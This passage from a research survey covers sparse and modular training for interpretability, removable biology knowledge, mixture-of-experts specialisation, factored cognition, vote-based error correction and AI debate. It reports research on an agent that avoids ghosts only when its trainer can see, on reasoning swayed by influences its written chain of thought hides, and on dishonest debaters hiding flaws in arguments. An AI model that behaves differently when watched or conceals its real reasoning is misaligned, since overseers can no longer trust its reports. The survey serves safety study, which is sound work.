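Drori also calls for a check of whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a corrected pruning method. The nearest evidence comes from image classifiers. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained classifiers and looked for the circuit behind each class. Zhang limited the amplification from rescaling, trained the circuits to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and compared circuits that matched their models equally well. The circuits in the sparser models had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but only because the models had fewer weights everywhere. They had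 slightly more nodes than the dense model's circuits, which averaged 15% of all nodes.

The same effect could explain part of OpenAI's factor of 16, which is based on edge counts. Drori counted nodes and still found an advantage for sparse models, but used the flawed pruning method. Zhang also removed weights after training, so there was less opportunity for those networks to become organised around a few connections.

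### Reading one weight at a time

One way to avoid this problem is to ablate a single weight and leave the rest of the model intact, so that no missing nodes distort the result. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when each weight matters across the whole range of training text, not just on one task.

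Their program sets a weight to zero and records the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". The program then tests each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss. If restoring it only on the tokens where a rule applies undoes 90% of the increase, the rule's recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only on the other tokens undoes 10%, the rule's inverse is 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of its recovery and 1 minus its inverse, which is 0.9 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all tokens. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. For the last column,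 a rule also had to score reliably well on average over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (general text) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

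The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share a design and training text. The share of weights that are interpretable is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. This supports the view that sparse training makes models easier to interpret, even if pruning misrepresents them. Roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed the strictest test.

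The other weights have no reliable description, though some may have a role that the rules can't express. Each rule is based on a few neighbouring tokens, so it can't easily describe a weight that matters inside an unfinished string, for instance. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same. And a rule describes only when a weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a neuron that responds to numbers. Its nine input weights have different rules, some for one-digit numbers and others for two or three digits, but someone would still have to work out what the neuron does with these inputs.

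### Looking for few connections in dense models

Because sparse training is so expensive, other researchers have tried to obtain sparse connections from models that already exist. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse ones,

W ≈ A · B.

The columns of A and the rows of B define intermediate units. Each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so people can study and ablate it separately. The method chooses the nonzero entries to keep the layer's output on sample text as close as possible to the original.

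Yan and colleagues did this for all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small. Small errors accumulated across the layers and left the loss at 3.90 nats. Adjusting the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting the text used to train GPT-2, and the sparse training used 2.9 billion. Both models kept about 32% of their weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that keep 1 in 1,000. The largest test, on a model with 27 billion parameters, replaced only one matrix.

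Developers can also retrain a dense model to concentrate one chosen behaviour in fewer connections. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removes the least important connections between components and trains a small add-on to reproduce the original model's outputs using the connections that remain. The method keeps a cut only if accuracy on the task and general language ability stay within 5%. In eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, the circuits for four behaviours were on average 8.1 times smaller than those the best existing search method found in the unmodified models.

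If a circuit is small, a program can test every subset of its connections to see whether a smaller circuit would work. A circuit with 13 connections, for example, has 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar ran this test on 19 circuits and found that 11 could not be made smaller. But the components of these circuits are whole attention heads and layers of neurons, whose internal workings are still opaque. The developer must also know in advance which behaviour to look for, and the circuit comes from the retrained model, which only approximates the original.

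A more ambitious goal is to read an entire dense model after deleting the connections that do nothing useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this at Anthropic on a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million "virtual weights", which are direct connections between things people can name more easily, such as tokens, positions and learned features.

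Some of these are interference weights, side effects of superposition that are useless or harmful. For instance, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Other connections normally outweigh it. Someone who read only the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the model had learned this pair.

Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights helped prediction on average, so a better way of picking out the harmful ones wouldn't make the model sparse. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a different set of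 features would solve this. For example, if the model treats tokens that end a word as a group, one connection from the group could replace separate connections from every token in it.

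## Training separate parts for separate skills

Modular training confines different skills to separate parts of a model, called modules, so a checker can work with whole modules instead of tracing individual connections. The checker can study one module without having to understand the rest, or remove the one that holds, say, knowledge of pathogens and test what the model can still do.

Designers can choose what each module learns by labelling the training data and using the labels to determine which weights are trained on which data. They can also train the network in a way that favours separate modules without specifying what each one should learn. This requires no labels, but somebody then has to find out what each module does.

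### Deciding which weights learn from which data

In ordinary training, any example can adjust any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that restricts which weights an example can adjust, based on the example's label. The whole network still makes each prediction, but the training program blocks the resulting adjustments to the restricted weights.

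Suppose a network adds the outputs of two blocks, A and B. The right output is 4 for general text and 6 for virology text. Each block has a separate weight for each kind of text, starting at zero. In ordinary training both blocks receive the same adjustments, so each learns half of each answer. With gradient routing, general text adjusts only A and virology text adjusts only B. The table lists the values for general text first, then those for virology text.

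| Training | Block A | Block B | Output after deleting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Routing, all texts labelled | 4, 0 | 0, 6 | 4, 0 |
| Routing, half the virology texts unlabelled | 4, 2 | 0, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Filtering, half the virology texts unlabelled | 4, 6 | None | 4, 6 |

Training on unlabelled virology texts adjusts both blocks. B therefore learns from all the virology text and A from only the unlabelled half, so B ends up with 4 of the 6 and A with 2. If a developer instead filtered out the labelled virology texts, the network would learn the full 6 from the unlabelled ones.

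Cloud and colleagues call the effect behind this advantage "absorption". Once B has learned something about virology from labelled text, it also improves the predictions on unlabelled text, which leaves less error for A to learn from. They saw signs of this in a model with 303 million parameters, where they routed only the word "California" to one number in the hidden state. That number also became associated with words they hadn't routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

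Their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, gave a less clear result. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on general web text (1.94 nats) than on text about hazardous biology (1.69 nats), so the rest of the model had come to depend on them. A short round of training on general text repaired most of the damage. After further training on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 nats above its original level for biology, compared with 0.03 for general text.

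### Removing biology from a language model

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, addresses this dependence. Its method, selective gradient masking, reserves some weights for the unwanted subject and sorts the training text into three groups. Text on the unwanted subject adjusts only the reserved weights. For some of the text clearly about other subjects, the program sets the reserved weights to zero before the model makes its prediction, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole model.

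Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and chose biology, 3.7% of the text, as the subject to remove. In each layer, they reserved the weights of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. After training, they set those weights to zero and compared the result with two models trained on filtered text. One was trained without the biology articles, and the other also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

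The table shows how much less compute, in per cent, an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A negative figure means it would need more.

| Subject | Selective gradient masking | Biology filtered out | Related subjects also filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38 | 7 | 67 |
| General knowledge | 5 | −10 | −15 |

The 5% for general knowledge, which the paper elsewhere gives as 6%, corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.05. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one because they were trained on more general text with the same total compute. Compared with the model that missed only biology, the multiplier is about 1.16, still far below the 100 to 1,000 for models with few connections. The loss was much larger in related subjects, where 38% corresponds to a multiplier of 1.6.

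To test whether the knowledge was gone, the researchers retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model's loss on biology. This took 350 steps after selective gradient masking or the stricter filter, and 325 after the other filter. It took only 50 after RMU, a method that tries to make a finished model unlearn a subject. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds as much as the original training text contained. But some of the knowledge came back more easily after masking. When the models started from equal general ability, the masked model's biology loss at first fell faster than that of the model that had missed only biology.

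Mislabelled text did little harm in a separate experiment, in which the researchers removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in two languages. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model learned about as much from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model learns from 965,000. Shilov and colleagues call this ratio leakage, and here it was 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but frontier models are thousands of times larger.

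A developer might also want to keep the complete model for approved biologists. But the settings that removed biology best also weakened the complete model's biology, which an ordinary model could match with 85% less compute. Looser settings reduced that figure to 30%, but they also left more biology after the deletion, which an ordinary model could match with 88% less compute rather than 99%.

### Several removable subjects in one model

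Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their design adds a small module for each sensitive subject to a large shared core. Training on text about a subject always adjusts that subject's module but adjusts the core only some of the time. On general text, the program occasionally switches on a random module, so the core learns to work with or without it.

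The team tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each configuration performed about as well as a model trained from scratch on data filtered to match. One training run with four modules produces 16 configurations, which would take 16 separate runs with filtering. A small amount of retraining recovered little of the removed knowledge, but it reversed most of the effect of a conventional unlearning method.

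The loss of general ability depends on how much text the developer routes. In a 26-million-parameter model with four removable story topics out of 48, performance on the other topics matched that of an ordinary model 94% of the way through its training, compared with 96% for filtering. In a variant where a fifth of the text belonged to removable topics, the figure was about 88%, whether that text was divided among 4 modules or 20. The 94% and 88% figures correspond to multipliers of 1.06 and 1.14.

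When half the labels were missing, the modular model performed on removed subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. With complete labels, however, a simpler method did about as well, which was to train a model on general text and then add a small adapter for each subject. Its main disadvantage was that the adapters interfered with one another when several were on.

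Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that removal became more effective as models grew, when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. However, they note in a summary of the work that larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its production models. Nobody yet knows whether the later training that turns such a model into an assistant would preserve the separation.

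### Rewarding separate clusters

Labels don't help with a skill that nobody thought to label, so other researchers have tried to make modules emerge from a general pressure on the weights. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave every neuron a position in space and penalised long connections, so neurons that worked together ended up close to one another. The modules were visible in a drawing of the network, but the tasks were simple, such as computing formulas. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already encouraged clusters in small image classifiers with little loss of accuracy.

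Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide each layer into clusters before training and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them. Their measure of separation is

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

Suppose a layer has two clusters, each with one input and one output. If the weights inside the clusters are 0.9 and 0.8, and the weights between them are 0.1 and 0.3, then C = 1.45/1.55, or about 0.94. Training minimises

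prediction loss − λ · C,

where a larger λ favours separation over accuracy. Ordinary training produces very little separation. When the researchers looked for two clusters in an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, the best division gave C = 0.6, and a random one would give 0.5.

They reported no loss of overall performance on small image classifiers, a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, or GPT-2 Small, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia. For GPT-2, however, they measured how far they could separate each layer's weights before performance fell, so complete separation might still reduce accuracy. They also did not separate the attention heads, which can carry information from one cluster to another.

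Golechha and colleagues tested what the clusters did by running the CIFAR-10 network with only one of its four clusters on, and then with only that cluster off. One cluster could recognise deer by itself, and the network failed on deer without it. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that clusters specialise. In a revised abstract, they say that their clustered models have smaller circuits than ordinary models but don't specialise in tasks any more than ordinary models do. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters. Rewarding separation therefore gives a checker less to search through, but it doesn't give each cluster a skill that can be named.

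### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models already have modules, because their developers wanted to save compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

y = Σ g_i · E_i(x),

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for experts it didn't choose. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 6% of its experts on any token, so it has 30 billion parameters but runs only about 3 billion at a time. If experts turned out to match nameable skills, a checker would get readable modules at no extra cost.

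*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) gives the most favourable evidence. It compared 12 models, some mixture-of-experts and some ordinary, by trying to detect 58 concepts from their activations. In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often nearly enough to detect a concept, while the ordinary models usually needed several. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time. Part of the advantage may come from the test, which kept the best result from any expert in any layer and so had more candidates to choose from in the mixture-of-experts models.

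Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the texts on which each had the strongest effect. Given these descriptions, another run of the model could pick out further texts on which each expert was active, and most experts scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert closed brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another completed the names of chemicals. They conclude that most experts do narrow tasks and seldom cover a broad subject such as biology. A developer therefore can't remove a model's knowledge of biology by deleting a single expert.

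A further test checked whether the descriptions predict an expert's effect on the output. When a prompt was written to suit an expert, that expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. However, the model tested, OLMoE, uses only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, so an expert could rank in the top eight by doing little more than being chosen. Experts were also unused on 80% of the prompts written for other experts, but an expert picked at random would be unused 87.5% of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that the descriptions predict when an expert runs than that they explain what it does.

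*RouterInterp* (2026) reaches a less encouraging conclusion. For each expert, it finds the 20 features that best predict whether the router will choose that expert, then groups them by meaning. The features spread over many groups, rather than the single group expected if the expert had one coherent subject. Both results can be right if a description fits the texts on which an expert has its strongest effect but misses much of its other work, which an auditor would also need to know about.

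Specialisation also differs between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model had a measurable preference for either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that nobody should expect routing to follow human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

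The most direct design that adds such a pressure is DEMix, which gives each labelled subject its own expert. Roland and colleagues found that DEMix performs poorly when some subjects have little text, because without a shared core each expert has to learn basic language on its own. *EMO* (2026) avoids labels by choosing a pool of experts for each document and making every token in the document use that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, the pools can specialise. The aim is to let a developer run one pool without the others.

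*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes a model with 559 million parameters whose experts receive recognisable groups of tokens, such as words about weather or law. An ordinary router trained with the same recipe produced groups of similar quality, so the cosine-similarity router wasn't the cause. The groups also show only which tokens each expert receives. Rossigneux (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, observed that even an expert with a clear speciality may be useless alone. Dense training produced specialists that relied on one another, while sparse training produced modules that worked individually.

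### Testing whether a skill has spread

Even perfect labels control only which weights learn from an example, and those weights may also become able to do other things. Cloud and colleagues found that a network trained to compress and reconstruct pictures of half the digits could reconstruct the other half with little error, despite never having seen them. They then trained a network on all ten digits, routed 0–4 to one half of its compressed code and 5–9 to the other, and penalised large values in the code. To test the separation, they trained a new decoder on the half meant for 5–9. It reconstructed those digits but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4, so little information about them had spread to that half.

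For language models, the basic test is to delete a module and measure the loss on the subject it was meant to handle. A high loss can be misleading, because deletion may damage the model in general, as it did in the 0.7-billion-parameter test, or merely make the model assign too little probability to certain words. Shilov and colleagues corrected the word probabilities before measuring the loss. Retraining is a harder test, but the result depends on the attacker's resources. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens per subject and expect that more data or compute would partly restore the knowledge, even in filtered models.

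Some skills overlap too much to separate. General biology includes much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon, so a model that is useful to doctors will keep some of the dangerous knowledge however the training data is labeled. A user can also paste missing information into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. At best, then, deletion can show a regulator that the model is about as capable in the subject as one that never trained on it.

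Unwanted behaviour is harder to label than a subject, but Cloud and colleagues tried a simple case. They trained an agent to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts on a small grid, where the trainer could only sometimes see which of the two it had reached. The agent could tell when the trainer would see, and with ordinary rewards it learned to avoid ghosts at those times and seek nearby ones otherwise. Gradient routing instead trained one expert for diamonds and another for ghosts, so the developer could then run only the diamond expert. When the trainer could see 5% of the squares, this did about as well as other methods with six times as much observation. It worked because the diamond expert could act sensibly by itself, which Cloud and colleagues don't expect to be true in general.

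## Splitting a task into steps that can be checked separately

Deleting a module can show that a model lacks a skill, but not whether a long piece of reasoning is sound. A developer can make reasoning checkable, while leaving the network opaque, by splitting the work into pieces small enough for a person or program to check. The nonprofit Ought presented this idea in 2018 and calls it factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes many workers who each do one small task with almost no context, and none of whom knows the big picture.

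Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 subquestions to copies of herself, who also have 15 minutes each. From her point of view, they reply instantly. This can add 25 hours of work. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies, the second level can add another 2,500 hours, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

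Suppose a hospital wants to know which of two infusion pumps, A or B, had the higher rate of overdoses last year. The worker at the top asks four subquestions.

| Subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many overdoses did pump A give? | 12 |
| For how many hours did pump A run? | 40,000 |
| How many overdoses did pump B give? | 9 |
| For how many hours did pump B run? | 20,000 |

The top worker then combines the answers. Pump A gave 3 overdoses per 10,000 hours and pump B gave 4.5, so the answer is B. The worker who counts pump A's overdoses can split that job by month and give each helper one month's log and a definition of "overdose". An auditor who doubts the result can recount March's overdoses or recalculate a rate without reading anything else. The hope is that people can supervise a task too large for anyone to judge as a whole by supervising each small step.

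### Training on the steps

No one can hire 10,000 people for each question, so models have to do most of the work. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed training them by iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the version that relies on imitation. Let Amp(M) be the procedure where a human answers a question with help from a model M. The developer trains M to imitate Amp(M), gives the human the improved M as a helper, and repeats. If the imitation were perfect, each round would add a level to the tree of workers that M stands in for. Christiano and colleagues tested their method only on algorithmic problems, where the model learned complex behaviour without an outside reward.

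After training, M answers directly, without producing the tree it learned to imitate. To check an answer, someone must make M split the question again and look at the pieces.

Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer* (2022) places this kind of training at one end of a spectrum. Under outcome supervision, the trainer looks only at the final result. The model can find whatever method works best, but the trainer has to know the right answer. A model that miscounted both pumps' overdoses and still answered "B" would also get full marks. Under process supervision, the trainer judges each count and the division. This is possible even if nobody knows which pump is worse, but it restricts the model to methods people can follow.

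### How errors add up

Splitting a task also creates more places to go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and a task needs 1,000 correct steps in a row, the chance of success is

0.99^1000 = 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

The simplest remedy is to do each step three times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three tries are wrong, which has a probability of

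3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003.

Voting among three tries at each step raises the chance that all 1,000 steps succeed to about 74%, but triples the number of calls to the model. Five tries per step raise the chance to 99%. Voting only on the finished answer would not work, because about one complete attempt in 23,000 contains no mistake.

These figures assume that the tries fail independently. Suppose instead that, on one of the 1,000 steps, the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

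| Tries per step | Success if every step is 99% accurate | Success with one hard step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 74% | 26% |
| 5 | 99% | 31% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

Adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win on the hard step, so with enough votes the task is almost certain to fail. The model's average accuracy per step is still 98.9%, so a developer who measured only the average would miss the problem.

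Early language models showed both the benefit of splitting a task and the way errors build up. The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3 work out expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) · 7) · 6. Writing out the intermediate steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% at the lowest difficulty level, but from 1.6% to only 17% two levels up. Padding the prompt with blanks, which gave the model extra computation without any steps, didn't help.

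### Judging arguments one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each judge sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A different expert added quotes that undermined the argument. The judges saw neither the review nor the rest of the argument. Some judges estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true, given its quotes, and others estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

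The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, with about four steps each. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Judging step by step, Ought accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. With a shorter version, in which quotes supported the main claim directly, it accepted 9 true claims and 2 false ones.

Ought saw the results before choosing the pass mark and the rule for combining the judges' estimates. Under a different rule, which passed a step if the 25th percentile of its estimates was above 50%, accuracy was 59% and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment shows that this method can catch some bad arguments, but not that it is reliable.

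Requiring every step to pass also rejects many good arguments. If judges pass a valid step 80% of the time, a true claim with four steps is accepted only 41% of the time.

### Whether the model uses the steps it writes

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Reading this reasoning is a useful check only if the answer depends on it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary chains of thought with two ways of breaking a question into subquestions, using an early version of Anthropic's Claude and 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

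One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions about when each band formed and answers them (1996 and 2004, respectively) in a single response. In factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate call that doesn't include the original question, then combines the answers in a final call.

To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning, had the model continue from there, and counted how often its final answer changed. In another test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer. The model's reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, so any drop in accuracy came from an influence that someone reading the reasoning couldn't see.

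| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a mistake | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 79.7 | | 63.1 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | 9.6 | 64.7 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6 | 28.7 | 56.5 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8 | 33.6 | 72.6 |

Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought, but its answers depended much more on the visible steps. It was also the most accurate method when the user made a misleading suggestion, because the calls that answered the subquestions didn't include it. Its accuracy still fell by 9.2 points, probably because the calls that split the question and combined the answers did include the suggestion. Decomposition within a single response was the most affected by the suggestion, so separating the contexts seems to matter more than the question-and-answer format.

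The evidence comes from one model that is now old, and nobody can observe its true reasoning to compare it with the written version. The methods also hardly differed in a test of another bias, in which the right answer to every example in the prompt was "A". When a model depends more on its written steps, a genuine mistake in one of them is more likely to spoil the answer.

### A million steps without an error

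Decomposition has had its most striking success on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that the best reasoning models of the time rarely got beyond five or six disks, and six disks can be solved in 63 moves.

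Their system used a separate call for every move. Each call gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the position after it. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

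p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The model made roughly one mistake in 1,000 moves. At that rate, if an answer must lead by three votes to be chosen, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. The lead needed for a given chance of completing the whole task correctly grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task ten times as long takes little more than ten times as much computation.

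The system also threw away any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Very long responses were right only about 90% of the time, and discarding suspicious responses reduced the number of moves for which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, but all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

The result shows that a weak model can carry out a very long plan reliably. The prompt supplied the plan, though, so the experiment didn't test whether decomposition helps a model find one. Voting also shows only that one model tends to repeat an answer, whereas a short program could check that each move is legal and follows the strategy.

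Voting was less reliable on a puzzle with harder steps. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two blocks of n pieces along a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy and used one call per move with the same kind of voting. The model solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side but only 16% with 12, though the solution is just 25 moves longer. At a few positions the model was wrong more than half the time, so the vote usually chose a wrong move, as in the example with one hard step. Different models had trouble with different positions, so a mixture of models might do better.

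Pushkin and Abbé try to remedy this by restoring some context. When the answers for a move disagree, their system has the model plan eight moves at a time from the current position and the previous one, and takes its votes from those plans. With this change, o4-mini could solve the puzzle with 13 pieces a side. The smallest possible steps are therefore not always best, although an eight-move plan takes more work to check than a single move.

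### Single models with the same budget

A team of ten workers uses more computation than one worker, so it may win because of the extra computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed this advantage by giving single models and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. The questions required combining several facts. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into ordered steps for a series of workers. In the parallel team, workers answered separate subquestions at the same time. The table gives the average accuracy of four models on two sets of questions, in per cent.

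| Limit on thinking tokens | Single model | Sequential team | Parallel team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 |

The teams beat the single model only at the lowest token limit, which is too low for useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, they were about 3 to 4 points behind on average, but the results varied widely between models. On the harder questions, an open model from DeepSeek scored 41.7% alone and 32.7% as a sequential team. On the easier questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well both ways. Newer versions of Gemini improved both designs, but the single model usually stayed slightly ahead.

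Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason. Everything a worker passes on comes from the material it received, so its message can't contain more information about the answer than the material did. A single model that used all the material perfectly would therefore do at least as well as any team. Real models don't use their material perfectly, and splitting the task can help when the material is confusing. When they replaced 70% of the tokens in the material with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single model, though it did worse when they replaced only 30%.

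*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies, points in the same direction. It counted 123 comparisons in which a team of models beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model could also sample several answers. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than single models that had repeated samples or a matched budget. That average isn't specific to decomposition, because the audit includes teams that debate as well as teams that divide up the work.

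These comparisons all measure what a developer gives up by using a team that is easier to check, without counting the easier checking as a benefit. For question answering, the loss seems to be a few percentage points, close to what Radhakrishnan and colleagues found with a much older model.

### What gets lost between the pieces

Some tasks seem to need understanding that builds up in one mind. Ought's own example is a question about supersymmetry, a theory in physics, which someone new to the subject can't learn enough to answer in 15 minutes. Helpers could write definitions and summaries, but whoever combines their work would still have only 15 minutes to understand it. Barnes and Christiano describe a related problem in *Debate update* (2020). Experts can be justifiably confident in many conclusions that they couldn't turn into an argument a layperson can check step by step, because their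 confidence rests on concepts and instincts learned from experience.

Meyerson and colleagues accept part of this objection, distinguishing insight from execution and claiming success only for execution. To extend the method, they suggest voting on how to split a task as well, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But multiplication is easy to split, since schoolchildren learn how. EleutherAI's results suggest that less obvious cases may be harder. On word problems with five options, GPT-3 scored about 22% when its prompt included worked solutions, while guessing would score 20%. The worked solutions left out some of the reasoning needed to get from the words to the calculation.

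The combined answer can also be wrong when every piece is correct. Suppose one of pump A's overdoses began late on 31 March and ended on 1 April. The workers with the March and April logs both count it, so the total includes it twice. Each count is right for its own month, so an auditor who recounts either month will find no error.

One false claim in Ought's experiment was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the characters as "kids" and "brats". Several remarks spread through the review suggested that they were older, including one that a character had graduated from college, but no short quote made this clear. Under the 25th-percentile rule, Ought accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

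Designers can add steps that check for problems spanning several parts of the task. For example, one worker could ask whether any overdose appears in two logs, and Ought suggests letting critics object in their own words as well as with quotes. These measures work for problems that somebody thinks to look for and that one worker can see in full. They work less well when the evidence lies in the overall effect of several paragraphs.

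Showing each model only one small step also has mixed consequences for safety. Meyerson and colleagues count it as an advantage, because the model has little opportunity to pursue a plan of its own or collude with other models. But if twenty models each write a harmless function, none of them can detect that the functions together make a virus, so somebody has to check the purpose of the whole task as well as the steps.

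### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a human judges. The debaters can split their arguments into subclaims, and the judge settles only the subclaim they still disagree on at the end. If the honest debater can always find the faulty subclaim, the judge can reach the right verdict on a very long argument by checking a small part of it.

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in both roles, using physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both sides might know that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

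A version of their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is known not to be prime but is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has none between X and its square root.
3. Therefore it is prime.

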